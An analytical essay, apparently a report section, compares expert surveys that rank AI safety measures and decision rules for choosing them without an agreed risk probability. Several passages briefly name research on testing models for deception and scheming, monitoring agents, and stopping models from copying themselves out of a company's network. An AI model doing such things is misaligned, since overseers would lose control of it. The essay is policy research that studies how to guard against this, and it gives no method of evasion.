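Three of the provisions in that table (incident reporting, independent audits and whistleblower protection) also do well when researchers ask experts which safety measures work. The order of such a ranking depends on what the researchers asked, who answered and how they turned the answers into scores. This matters to anyone with a limited budget, for whom a ranked list is appealing because it seems to avoid the argument about probabilities. Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 made very different choices about questions, respondents and scoring.

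### Measures that experts expect to work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that a law could impose on developers of the largest models. The experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and harmful discrimination. The researchers asked them to take for granted that the law would compel developers to adopt each measure, that developers would carry it out properly, and that a competent regulator would supervise them.

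Eight measures did best. The table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed, across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's own testing | 63–83% |
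| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% |

Uuk and colleagues single out the first three because agreement on them was high for every risk and experts often picked them among their ten favourite measures. Almost two-thirds of the experts picked audits.

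Support for other measures depended more on the risk. Agreement about filtering varied by 33 percentage points. In comments that may explain the variation, several experts thought filtering could catch requests about weapons or cyberattacks, where harmful content is fairly easy to define, but many doubted that it could recognise bias or a threat to democracy. They had similar doubts about checking customers' identities and about making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Careful selection of training data, by contrast, had most support as a remedy for bias. A regulator worried about one danger therefore needs a ranking for that danger. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, for example, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) selected seven strategies solely for AI-enabled biological threats.

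These percentages show how many experts think a measure works, but not how well they think it works. A measure that removes a twentieth of a risk could get 90% agreement, while one that removes half gets only 60%. Uuk and colleagues also left out most questions of cost, and they warn that an expert who agrees that a measure works doesn't necessarily want it adopted.

The assumption of a competent regulator matters most for incident reporting, since reports prevent little unless somebody acts on them. Several experts objected that the measures' effectiveness depended heavily on such "ifs".

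### When cost enters the ranking

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) did include cost in *Expert Survey*, which covers technical research instead of legal duties. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated areas from a list of 105, choosing the fields they knew. They used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
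- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The IAPS team then multiplied the two averages:

**Promise = average importance × average tractability**

The table shows the five most promising areas, followed by eight that the team considered important but not tractable with that much money and time.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
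|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Testing for help with CBRN weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 12 |
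| Confidential computing (protecting data while a chip is using it) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Securing model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Securing hardware and software supply chains | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 |
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 52 |
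| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 | Below 50 |

"Not tractable" is rather strong for the last eight, since only two of them averaged below 3, the "neutral" score. One of the eight, understanding how models reason, is also on the team's list of the 15 most promising areas. The IAPS team thinks these problems probably need larger programmes lasting several years, so a government with $200 million to spend should not simply fund areas in order of their promise ranking.

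Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, published separate rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness. The authors come mainly from RAND and Irregular, a company that tests and audits the security of AI systems. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of candidate projects, and seven others rated the effort each would take, including organisational difficulty as well as money. The researchers counted existing efforts themselves and calculated:

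**Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

In the formula, the "+ 1" stands for the new project, which gets an equal share of the value. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the value.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI by other states | Shared hub of security tools and guidance |
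| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for simulated attacks on AI systems |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents have permission to do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Studying how an AI could attack the systems it runs on |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
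| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI abilities could affect society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof that an AI cannot take certain actions | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Only two projects appear in both columns. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the cost-effective projects supply basic tools the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need government action, large institutions or deep technical research.

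The formula weights these practical differences heavily. Confidential computing scored about five times as high as the resource hub for importance (42.73 against 8.75), but the hub scored about a hundred times as high for cost-effectiveness (2.29 against 0.02). These scores imply a denominator of about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The second list therefore mostly ranks projects by how easy they are and how few others are working on them. The hub comes first on it despite having the lowest importance score of any project on either list.

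Audit protocols were one of the few projects that did well on both importance and cost-effectiveness. They reached the top ten for importance and came second on cost-effectiveness, with a score of 1.74. But the published cost-effectiveness list omits them and includes background checks, which ranked eleventh.

### How scoring changes the order

The IAPS ratings record how strongly people agreed with a statement, so a 4 doesn't represent twice as much importance or tractability as a 2. This weakens the case for multiplying the two ratings, even though the value of research depends on both the chance of progress and what progress would achieve.

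Even numbering the answers differently can change the order. Access control scores 13.06, and tamper-proofing, which averages 3.57 on both questions, scores 12.76. If the IAPS team had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, tamper-proofing would have led 6.61 to 6.56.

The five-point scale also hides large differences. Among the 50 highest-ranked areas, average importance ranges only from 3.57 to 5.00, so the most important area gets 1.4 times the weight of the least important. If solving one problem would prevent ten times as much harm as solving another, the product of importance and tractability could not show it, and a moderate difference in tractability could reverse their order. Access control, for example, tied for third in importance but ranked 44th for promise.

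Gekker and colleagues tried to avoid this by stretching the importance scale before averaging. They converted the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, based on the wording of their scoring guide, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s.

The stretched scale determined which project came first. It puts the deterrence strategy first and confidential computing fourth. If people gave whole-number scores, the published averages imply that nine people rated deterrence: four gave it 5, two gave it 4, two gave it 3 and one gave it 2. Eleven rated confidential computing, with four 5s and seven 4s. On a plain average, confidential computing would score 4.36 and deterrence 4.0, which would put deterrence behind six of the other nine projects in the original top ten.

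The stretched scale may still be closer to what participants meant, if they saw a 5 as vastly more important than a 4. But it makes the ranking depend on very few people. One person changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the deterrence score by 10 points, and fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth.

Researchers can also change a ranking by combining measures. Before their main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 workshop attendees to rate 37 measures. Ethics reviews and "dual control", which requires two people to make critical decisions, were among the five lowest-rated. The team then combined versions of both with board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audits to form "risk-focused governance structures", which finished among the top eight in the main survey. Incident reporting and security information sharing were also rated separately at the workshop, and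 neither made the top five. The main survey combined them into one measure, which had the highest agreement. Different people answered the main survey, so combining the measures may not explain the change, but people can support a package when they value only one part of it.

Gekker and colleagues' second-ranked priority combines three projects that differ greatly in difficulty. Recommending how companies should report incidents scored 0.59 for cost-effectiveness, getting governments to share intelligence with AI companies scored 0.14, and building an organisation for sharing information across industry and government scored 0.08. The priority ranks second for importance because of intelligence sharing and sixth for cost-effectiveness because of the reporting recommendations, so the two ranks come from different projects.

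### Who answered

Forecasting new abilities ranks first in *Expert Survey*, but only three people rated its importance. All three gave it a 5, and if one had answered 4, it would have dropped to third. The evidence is firmer for some lower-ranked areas. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden abilities, which came sixth, and nine rated the monitoring of agents. Research on evaluation methods, which came 14th, had 14 ratings for importance and 15 for tractability, and the raters disagreed unusually little. The IAPS team excluded 29 areas from the ranking because too few people had rated them.

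Respondents also had some reason to favour their own work. The team mainly invited researchers whose papers it had used as examples for each area, then asked whether $10 million would bring progress in each area. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. The team calls this a strong signal for funders, but researchers assessing their own fields would be expected to give such answers. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check for this bias. The response rate was also low, at about one in ten.

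Uuk and colleagues had a higher response rate, 25%, but only about six of their 76 experts worked in industry. Academics and people from nonprofits made up four-fifths of the sample. They may understand the dangers well but know little about what engineers would have to do to prepare for an audit.

The conflict of interest is more direct in *AI Security Priorities*. Irregular sells simulated attacks and security audits, which both appear among the priorities, and its staff helped to design the scoring method. Gekker and colleagues disclose this prominently. RAND also told its independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them whether the method could favour Irregular. These steps make deliberate bias less likely, but people still tend to think the work they do for a living is important.

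All three studies favour testing models for dangerous abilities or having outsiders examine developers' systems. IAPS's respondents and the security panel both consider confidential computing important and difficult. But the studies draw on overlapping groups of experts. Joe O'Brien, a lead author of the IAPS study, and Sella Nevo, a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, both answered Uuk's survey. Where the studies agree, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from three unconnected groups.

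They also started from different lists. IAPS deliberately left out governance measures, so whistleblower protection could not appear in its ranking.

### Measures that overlap or need each other

The three highest-ranked measures aren't necessarily the best three to fund together, because they may miss the same dangerous models. Risk assessments, third-party audits and outside checks of a company's testing are all meant to find dangerous abilities before release. Suppose each would catch half of all dangerous models. If they fail independently, the three together catch 87.5%. If they all rely on the same flawed tests, they may catch only 50%, the same as one measure alone.

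Other measures are worth little alone. One workshop participant told Uuk and colleagues that audits are powerful only if somebody has defined acceptable risk and can stop the release of a model that fails. Audits and binding risk limits therefore depend on each other, but the survey scores them separately.

Asking the experts to choose ten measures partly addressed this problem. A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in these combinations than alone, while access for outside researchers ranked lower, perhaps because audits serve some of the same purposes. Uuk and colleagues warn that these shifts may reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey. They also report how often experts selected each measure, but these frequencies don't show which set of ten would work best.

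The IAPS ranking has a similar weakness. By the team's count, eight of its top ten areas help people anticipate or detect dangerous abilities, while several of the important but difficult areas concern protecting the models. A funder who funded research strictly in order of promise could learn that a model was dangerous and still be unable to stop someone from stealing it.

### Would the rankings survive a lower risk estimate?

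Incident reporting scored well across four kinds of harm, which makes it a robust choice for someone unsure which harm to expect, but not necessarily a worthwhile one for someone who considers all four unlikely. Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would reduce each risk, which concerns *e* in the formula for net value. A sceptic could agree that audits would halve a risk and still think the risk was very small to begin with.

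Suppose an audit programme costs $30 million a year, has co-benefits of $5 million, and removes 5% of the risk of a $100 billion harm. It breaks even if the annual probability of that harm is 0.5%. The median forecaster in the surveys of epidemic risk, who puts the probability at 0.3%, would reject the programme, while the most worried quarter, who put it at 1% or more, would fund it. They could disagree about funding the programme even if they all strongly agreed that audits work.

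A measure that works against several harms is easier to justify at low risk estimates than one at the same price that works equally well against only one, because the benefits add up. If the same programme also removed 5% of three other harms of equal size and probability, each harm would need a probability of only 0.125% to justify the cost. The median forecaster would then approve the programme, but someone who put each risk at 0.005% still would not.

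The other two studies don't settle the matter either. IAPS asked about reducing the risk of severe harm without asking how large that risk is. Participants in Gekker's workshop rated each project's importance for AI security, and their ratings probably include their own views of the danger, which nobody can now separate out. None of the three studies scored co-benefits, so their rankings can't identify a no-regret measure. A shared hub of security guidance might be one, since routine security improvements also help against ordinary thieves, but its high cost-effectiveness score doesn't establish that.

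### Opinion and measurement

Surveys would be more useful if they asked experts to estimate the risk with and without a safeguard, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics. The two answers give an estimate of *e* that a decision-maker can use and dispute, though it is still an opinion.

At least one measure on Uuk's list now has direct evidence, because Anthropic has since tested filtering in its work on classifiers. The experts answered before those results came out, and they supported filtering less consistently than incident reporting, for which they cited the success of similar systems in aviation. The newer evidence shouldn't automatically put filtering first, because the share of attempts blocked on one model doesn't measure *e*.

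Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. Incident rates will need careful interpretation, because a successful reporting law should make recorded incidents rise at first, as companies disclose failures they used to keep quiet. A better test of the law would be how often a company suffers a failure that another has already reported. If that rate doesn't fall, companies probably aren't reading the reports.

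## How can measures be ranked without an agreed probability?

Better incident data could reduce disagreement about how well a measure works, but people would still disagree about how likely the harm is. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing without an agreed probability. These rules can lead to different choices from the same figures, so each rule's assumptions matter.

In this invented example, a company can fund only one of four measures this year against a harm that would cost $100 billion. Its three advisers put the probability of the harm this year at 0.001%, 0.1% and 5%, and none can persuade the others. The table's last three columns show net value, calculated with the formula from the first section, and its amounts are in millions of dollars.

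| Measure | Cost | Co-benefit | Share of risk removed | Net value at 0.001% | At 0.1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent testing | 20 | 30 | 5% | +10 | +15 | +260 |
| Incident reporting | 5 | 2 | 5% | −3 | +2 | +247 |
| Protecting model weights | 200 | 40 | 20% | −160 | −140 | +840 |
| Delaying a release | 1,000 | 0 | 30% | −1,000 | −970 | +500 |

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

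*Expected value* is the average result, with each case counted according to its probability. The advisers have no agreed probabilities, but they might treat the three cases as equally likely. Weight protection then has the highest expected value, at +$180 million, followed by agent testing (+$95 million), incident reporting (+$82 million) and the delay (−$490 million).

Giving the advisers' estimates equal probability favours the most worried adviser, although it looks neutral. It produces an average annual risk of 1.7%, which is 17 times the middle adviser's figure and comes almost entirely from the most worried adviser's estimate. Weight protection has a higher expected value than testing only if the average risk is above 1.13%, so a sceptic who accepted this compromise would be conceding that weight protection ranks above testing.

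*Maximin*, the rule Tokson used to defend regulation, ranks measures by how good their worst result is. Agent testing comes first here because its worst result is a gain of about $10 million. The other three measures all lose money if the risk is 0.001%.

Tokson's rule, maximin, now favours the least demanding choice because the table compares each measure with doing nothing. The worst case for a safety measure is then that the danger was negligible and the money was wasted. Tokson was comparing total outcomes, including the catastrophe. If the company also counts the expected loss from the harm, the worst case for every measure is a 5% risk, and weight protection does best, with an expected loss of $4.16 billion against $4.74 billion for testing. Maximin can therefore support either measure, depending on whether the company compares measures with doing nothing or by their total expected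 loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best available option in the same case. The loss from the harm itself therefore cancels out, which avoids the problem of the starting point.

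| Measure | Regret at 0.001% | At 0.1% | At 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent testing | 0 | 0 | 580 | 580 |
| Incident reporting | 13 | 13 | 593 | 593 |
| Protecting model weights | 170 | 155 | 0 | 170 |
| Delaying a release | 1,010 | 985 | 340 | 1,010 |

Weight protection ranks above testing because the company loses less if that choice proves wrong. If it chooses weight protection and the risk turns out to be negligible, it is $170 million worse off than with testing. If it chooses testing and the risk is 5%, it is $580 million worse off than with weight protection.

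Agent testing is the only no-regret measure of the four, assuming it can't backfire, but it doesn't minimise regret. A no-regret measure never does worse than doing nothing, whereas minimax regret compares each measure with the best alternative. A company that can fund only one measure may well regret choosing a small, certain gain when a much larger one was available. If it could fund several, it would choose testing anyway and debate whether to add weight protection.

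### When an extra option changes the order

Now suppose the company could instead spend the year on a product feature worth $500 million whatever the risk. The net values of the four safety measures stay the same, but their regrets rise in the two low-risk cases, where the best available result goes from $10 million or $15 million to $500 million. Weight protection's largest regret therefore rises from $170 million to $660 million. Agent testing's regret in those cases rises only to $490 million, so its largest regret is still the $580 million from the 5% case. Adding the product feature as an option has therefore moved agent testing above weight protection in the ranking.

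An option that nobody should choose can also change the order. The feature is arguably worth building, since its largest regret, $340 million, is the smallest on the list. But suppose a manager proposes letting agents work unsupervised, which would earn $500 million and raise the risk by half. Its net value is about +$500 million, +$450 million and −$2 billion in the three cases, and its largest regret is $2.84 billion, by far the worst on the list. With that proposal on the list in place of the feature, the top-ranked measure changes from weight protection to agent testing.

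A long-standing objection to minimax regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Many decision theorists hold that it shouldn't, a principle called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Expected value and maximin both satisfy this principle because they score each option separately. Violating it invites manipulation, since someone who disliked spending on weight protection could move it off the top of the list by proposing a reckless option.

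Defenders of the rule can say that regret is about missed opportunities, so it should depend on what those opportunities were. That is a fair answer for the product feature, which the company could really have built, but not for the reckless proposal. A company that uses minimax regret should at least settle its list of serious options before calculating the results, and check whether removing any of them changes the winner.

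### Testing plans against many futures

Three cases are too few to represent everything that people disagree about. *Robust decision making* (RDM) uses a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions.

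Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on goals, options and uncertain quantities. They run a model with many combinations of values and look for the conditions under which each plan fails. They then try to improve the plans and test them again. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) uses an early study by Robalino and Lempert as its main illustration. The study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures. The combination could do better than taxes alone if buyers had varied preferences and either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it.

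That kind of answer is useful because people can argue about the conditions without first agreeing on a forecast. In the four-measure example, weight protection beats agent testing when:

**p × (share of risk removed by weight protection − 5%) × L > $170 million**

If weight protection removes 20% of the risk of a $100 billion harm, the annual risk has to be above 1.13% for the protection to be worth its cost. If thieves find ways around it and it removes only 10% of the risk, the annual risk has to be above 3.4%. If the harm would cost $1 trillion and the protection removes 20% of the risk, an annual risk of 0.11% is enough. Advisers who disagree about weight protection can use these thresholds to see which assumptions they disagree on, such as the size of the harm or how easily thieves could get around the protection.

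Knowing where a plan fails can also suggest a better one. Weight protection fails mainly because it costs so much when the risk is low. Suppose a cheaper version costs $60 million, keeps the $40 million of co-benefits from ordinary security and removes 15% of the risk. Its net values are −$20 million, −$5 million and +$730 million, and its largest regret is $110 million, less than the original version's. None of the rules in the previous two subsections would have produced this option.

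RDM is less helpful for ranking the final options. Its developers usually recommend a plan with small regret across a wide range of futures, but the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance on how small the regret must be. If the company will accept a regret of up to $200 million, weight protection passes in all three cases and testing in two. If the limit is $100 million, testing still passes in two cases but weight protection in only one.

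Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the method relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. An analyst who counts how many futures a plan does well in counts each future equally, so the result depends on how the analyst chose them. If the analyst uses risks spaced evenly between 0.001% and 5%, weight protection beats testing in 77% of the futures. If the analyst instead gives each tenfold range an equal share, with as many futures between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.01% and 0.1%, weight protection beats testing in only 17%, even though the model and the measures are the same.

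RDM researchers have partly anticipated this criticism. They can test a plan against many sets of probabilities as well as many futures, and some say the method only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, without determining the best strategy. The objection doesn't apply to this more modest claim, but the decision-maker still has to do the ranking. In 2020 there was little evidence that the method leads to better decisions, because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, it was too new to have a track record.

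### How wrong can the estimate be?

*Info-gap analysis*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. For each option, the analyst then works out how wrong the estimate could be before the result might fall below the minimum. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose the company's best estimate of the annual risk is 2%. If it only wants to avoid losing money, agent testing is the most robust choice because it makes a gain at any risk, while weight protection avoids a loss only if the risk is at least 0.8%. If the company wants a net value of at least $100 million, weight protection leaves more room for error in the estimate, because it reaches that target at a risk of 1.3%, compared with 1.8% for testing. The choice switches from testing to weight protection when the required net value exceeds about $67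 million.

The choice should depend on what the company needs. A manager who must show that the safety budget paid for itself should choose differently from one who wants a substantial reduction in risk. Ben-Haim (2012) adds that such robust decisions are sometimes also good bets in the probabilistic sense.

Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic, argues in *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty* that the method is a simple maximin model "in disguise". His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) also quotes the opposing argument from a paper by Ben-Haim and Jeske, who say there is no worst case because nobody knows how large the error could be and it has no upper limit. The method does resemble maximin, since each calculation looks for the worst result within a given error, but the analyst doesn't have to fix the size of the error beforehand.

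For AI risk, the more serious difficulty is choosing the starting estimate. If the company starts from the middle adviser's 0.1%, weight protection loses money even if that estimate is correct, so it has no robustness. If the company starts from 5%, weight protection would still break even if the estimate were six times too high. The advisers could agree on how to do the analysis and still disagree about which estimate to start from.

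### Plans that change course

An *adaptive plan* sets out what to do now, which signs to watch for and what to do if they appear. The 2026 proposal *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* uses the board game Othello to explain how adaptive plans fit with RDM. A player would do better to test a general strategy on a huge number of games, note the positions where it does badly and start playing while teammates work out what to do in those positions. If the player instead planned the whole game around the opponent's most likely moves, one unexpected move would ruin the plan.

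In the four-measure example, suppose that a year of monitoring would reveal the true risk and that switching measures costs nothing. If the company starts with agent testing and the risk turns out to be 5%, it loses $580 million compared with the best choice before it switches. If it starts with weight protection and the risk is negligible, it loses $170 million before it switches to testing. Committing to weight protection for ten years could waste $1.7 billion. By the standard of regret, the company should therefore start with weight protection, although it is more expensive, and be ready to drop it if the risk proves negligible.

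The developers' frontier safety frameworks are adaptive plans of a sort, with capability thresholds as triggers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, approves of these triggers but objects that each company mainly watches its own models, one type of danger at a time. The frameworks have no clear triggers or agreed responses for a model that copies itself out of a company's network but can't improve itself further, or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

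Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Officials could then spot gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis. The registry could also require organisations to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

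Choosing the triggers is still difficult. If they go off too easily, people stop taking them seriously and press for looser standards, and if they go off too rarely, harm builds up unnoticed. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* adds that governments and companies may keep the relevant information secret for as long as possible. The sign might then appear only when it is time to act, leaving no time to prepare. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early, but this would help only if they also have the information.

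All six methods still require people to agree on something:

| Method | What people still have to agree on | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The probability of each case | Weight protection, if the cases are equally likely |
| Maximin | The cases, and what to compare outcomes with | Agent testing, compared with doing nothing |
| Minimax regret | The cases and the full list of options | Weight protection |
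| Robust decision making | The model, the ranges and how much regret is acceptable | Weight protection, if a regret of $200 million is acceptable |
| Info-gap analysis | A best estimate and a minimum result | Agent testing for a low minimum, weight protection for a higher one |
| Adaptive plan | What to watch for and how to respond | Weight protection, then testing if the risk proves low |

### Jones's estimate of the total budget

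These methods choose between measures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, tries to estimate how much society should spend altogether. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

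In Jones's model, one representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending reduces the risk, but each extra dollar does less than the one before:

**Remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]**

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, x is the amount spent, α is how effective the spending is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. To set α, Jones asks how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem.

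| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline values, and counting only people alive now, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Giving some value to one future generation raises it to 29.5%.

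Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from its range. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1%, roughly $290 billion a year for the United States, was best in 65.1% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. A compromise budget, above zero but below 1%, was best in fewer than 2%.

Jones gives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

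**Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP × years available × willingness to pay < 1**

*Willingness to pay* is the value of the lives that spending could save on average, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk over the decade were below about a third of 1% and the other assumptions stayed the same, the left side would be below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

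Many informed people put the risk near or below that level, including participants in the forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite. Jones's simulations treat every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, so only one in twenty has a risk below 0.1%. The 65.1% is therefore a share of the combinations he chose to consider, not the probability that large spending is right. The upper limit also has a large effect. When Jones raised it to 10%, the average best share rose to 20.7%, and the proportion of simulations in which spending nothing was best fell to 12.8%.

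The 8.1% average also needn't be the best budget for a real government, which has to choose one without knowing the true values. In each simulation, Jones calculates the best budget for someone who knows those values, and then averages the results.

The assumptions about effectiveness have the least evidence behind them. Nobody has spent close to a year's GDP on AI safety, and the formula assumes that the first dollars achieve the most, which may be wrong if there are too few trained researchers to use the money well. The model also treats all safety spending as one product, so it can't be used to choose between agent testing and weight protection. It takes AI development as given, which excludes slowing down. Because the same representative person pays and benefits, it also can't show who would refuse to pay.

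Even so, Jones makes a strong case that a large budget can be justified without caring about the distant future, contrary to a common argument for doing little. He derives large budgets from the values governments ordinarily place on the lives of people already alive. Someone who rejects his conclusion has to claim that the risk is very small or that spending would barely reduce it.

### Why robust choices still depend on judgement

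Minimax regret is an extreme response to *ambiguity*, meaning unknown odds. Suppose the three advisers come to agree on a 90% chance that the risk is 0.001%, a 9% chance that it is 0.1% and a 1% chance that it is 5%. The expected value of weight protection is then −$148 million, compared with +$13 million for agent testing. Minimax regret still picks weight protection, because it does not use these probabilities. Critics reasonably object that a rule designed for unknown odds is a poor one as soon as people have some information about them.

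A company could leave out the least plausible cases, but somebody has to decide which ones those are, and in the example that decision determines which measure ranks first. The next table keeps the two lower cases and varies only the highest risk the company is willing to consider.

| Highest annual risk considered | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.3% | Agent testing |
| About 2.3% to 18.5% | Protecting model weights |
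| Above about 18.5% | Delaying a release |

The middle adviser has no influence, since removing the 0.1% case changes none of these choices. Anyone who persuades the company to include a more extreme case can change the decision without showing that the case is likely.

Climate researchers draw their cases from a shared set of social and economic scenarios that many experts helped to build, which makes it harder for one team to pick the scenarios that suit it. A company or regulator could ask sceptics and worried experts to propose cases before anyone sees the results. It could also publish a table like the one above, so that readers who disagree about the highest plausible risk can find the choice that follows from their own view.

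Unforeseen effects are harder to deal with because nobody can put them on the list of cases. If managers trust tested agents too much, as in the earlier example, and testing adds 1% to the risk, the net value of testing at a risk of 5% is −$40 million. Once that case is on the list, each of the four measures loses money in at least one case, and maximin recommends doing nothing. This result comes from measuring everything against doing nothing, which makes inaction look free of risk, so it isn't evidence that inaction is safe.

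Some people who accept this objection use a weaker rule and reject an option only if another option does better in every case. This works quite well without the backfire. Agent testing beats incident reporting in all three cases, and weight protection beats the delay in all three, so only testing and weight protection remain. But with the backfire included, incident reporting beats testing in one case, so the rule can no longer reject it. If people can imagine a way for every measure to go wrong, including safety research and the training of officials, the rule may reject nothing.

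Doing nothing can have unforeseen effects too, so the possibility of such effects doesn't justify inaction. It is a better reason to start with measures that a company or government can reverse, and to check whether they work. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that none of the methods it reviews for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique and robust answer, even though climate economists have far more data than anyone studying AI catastrophes.

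### Has anyone tried this on AI policy?

At least one researcher has applied robust decision making to AI, though to its economic effects rather than its safety. The RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of possible futures. The model separated automation that replaces workers from automation that improves work machines already do. All the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for the second kind, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality.

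Sytsma compared the policies by their regret and by how often they achieved the desired result. Mogensen and Thorstad's question about hidden probabilities applies to the second measure, because it depends on which futures the model includes and how many there are of each kind. The finding about incentives is more convincing because it held for several goals.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI safety measures. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* says its author had seen no computer modelling of this type in AI governance, and proposes a consultancy to supply it. Mengesha argues for applying RDM to frontier AI but does not apply it.

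Other groups have explored a few futures in depth. In July 2026, Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 leaders from AI companies, labour groups, civil society and international organisations to Washington. They worked through two very different scenarios for AI and looked for actions worth taking in either. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Exercises like these can reveal problems that a computer model probably wouldn't, such as a missing phone number or an agency with no legal authority. But they can't show how a plan performs across thousands of combinations of risk, cost and effectiveness.

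The hardest part of a full study would be modelling how each measure changes the chance of harm. Robalino and Lempert could use economic theory and data to limit the range of values they tested. There is no comparable data for an AI catastrophe, so almost any combination of values might seem plausible. Cybercrime is a more promising place to start. Researchers could add the cost and effect of safeguards to Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks, test which safeguards do well across the ranges of estimates, and compare the results with real losses a few years later.

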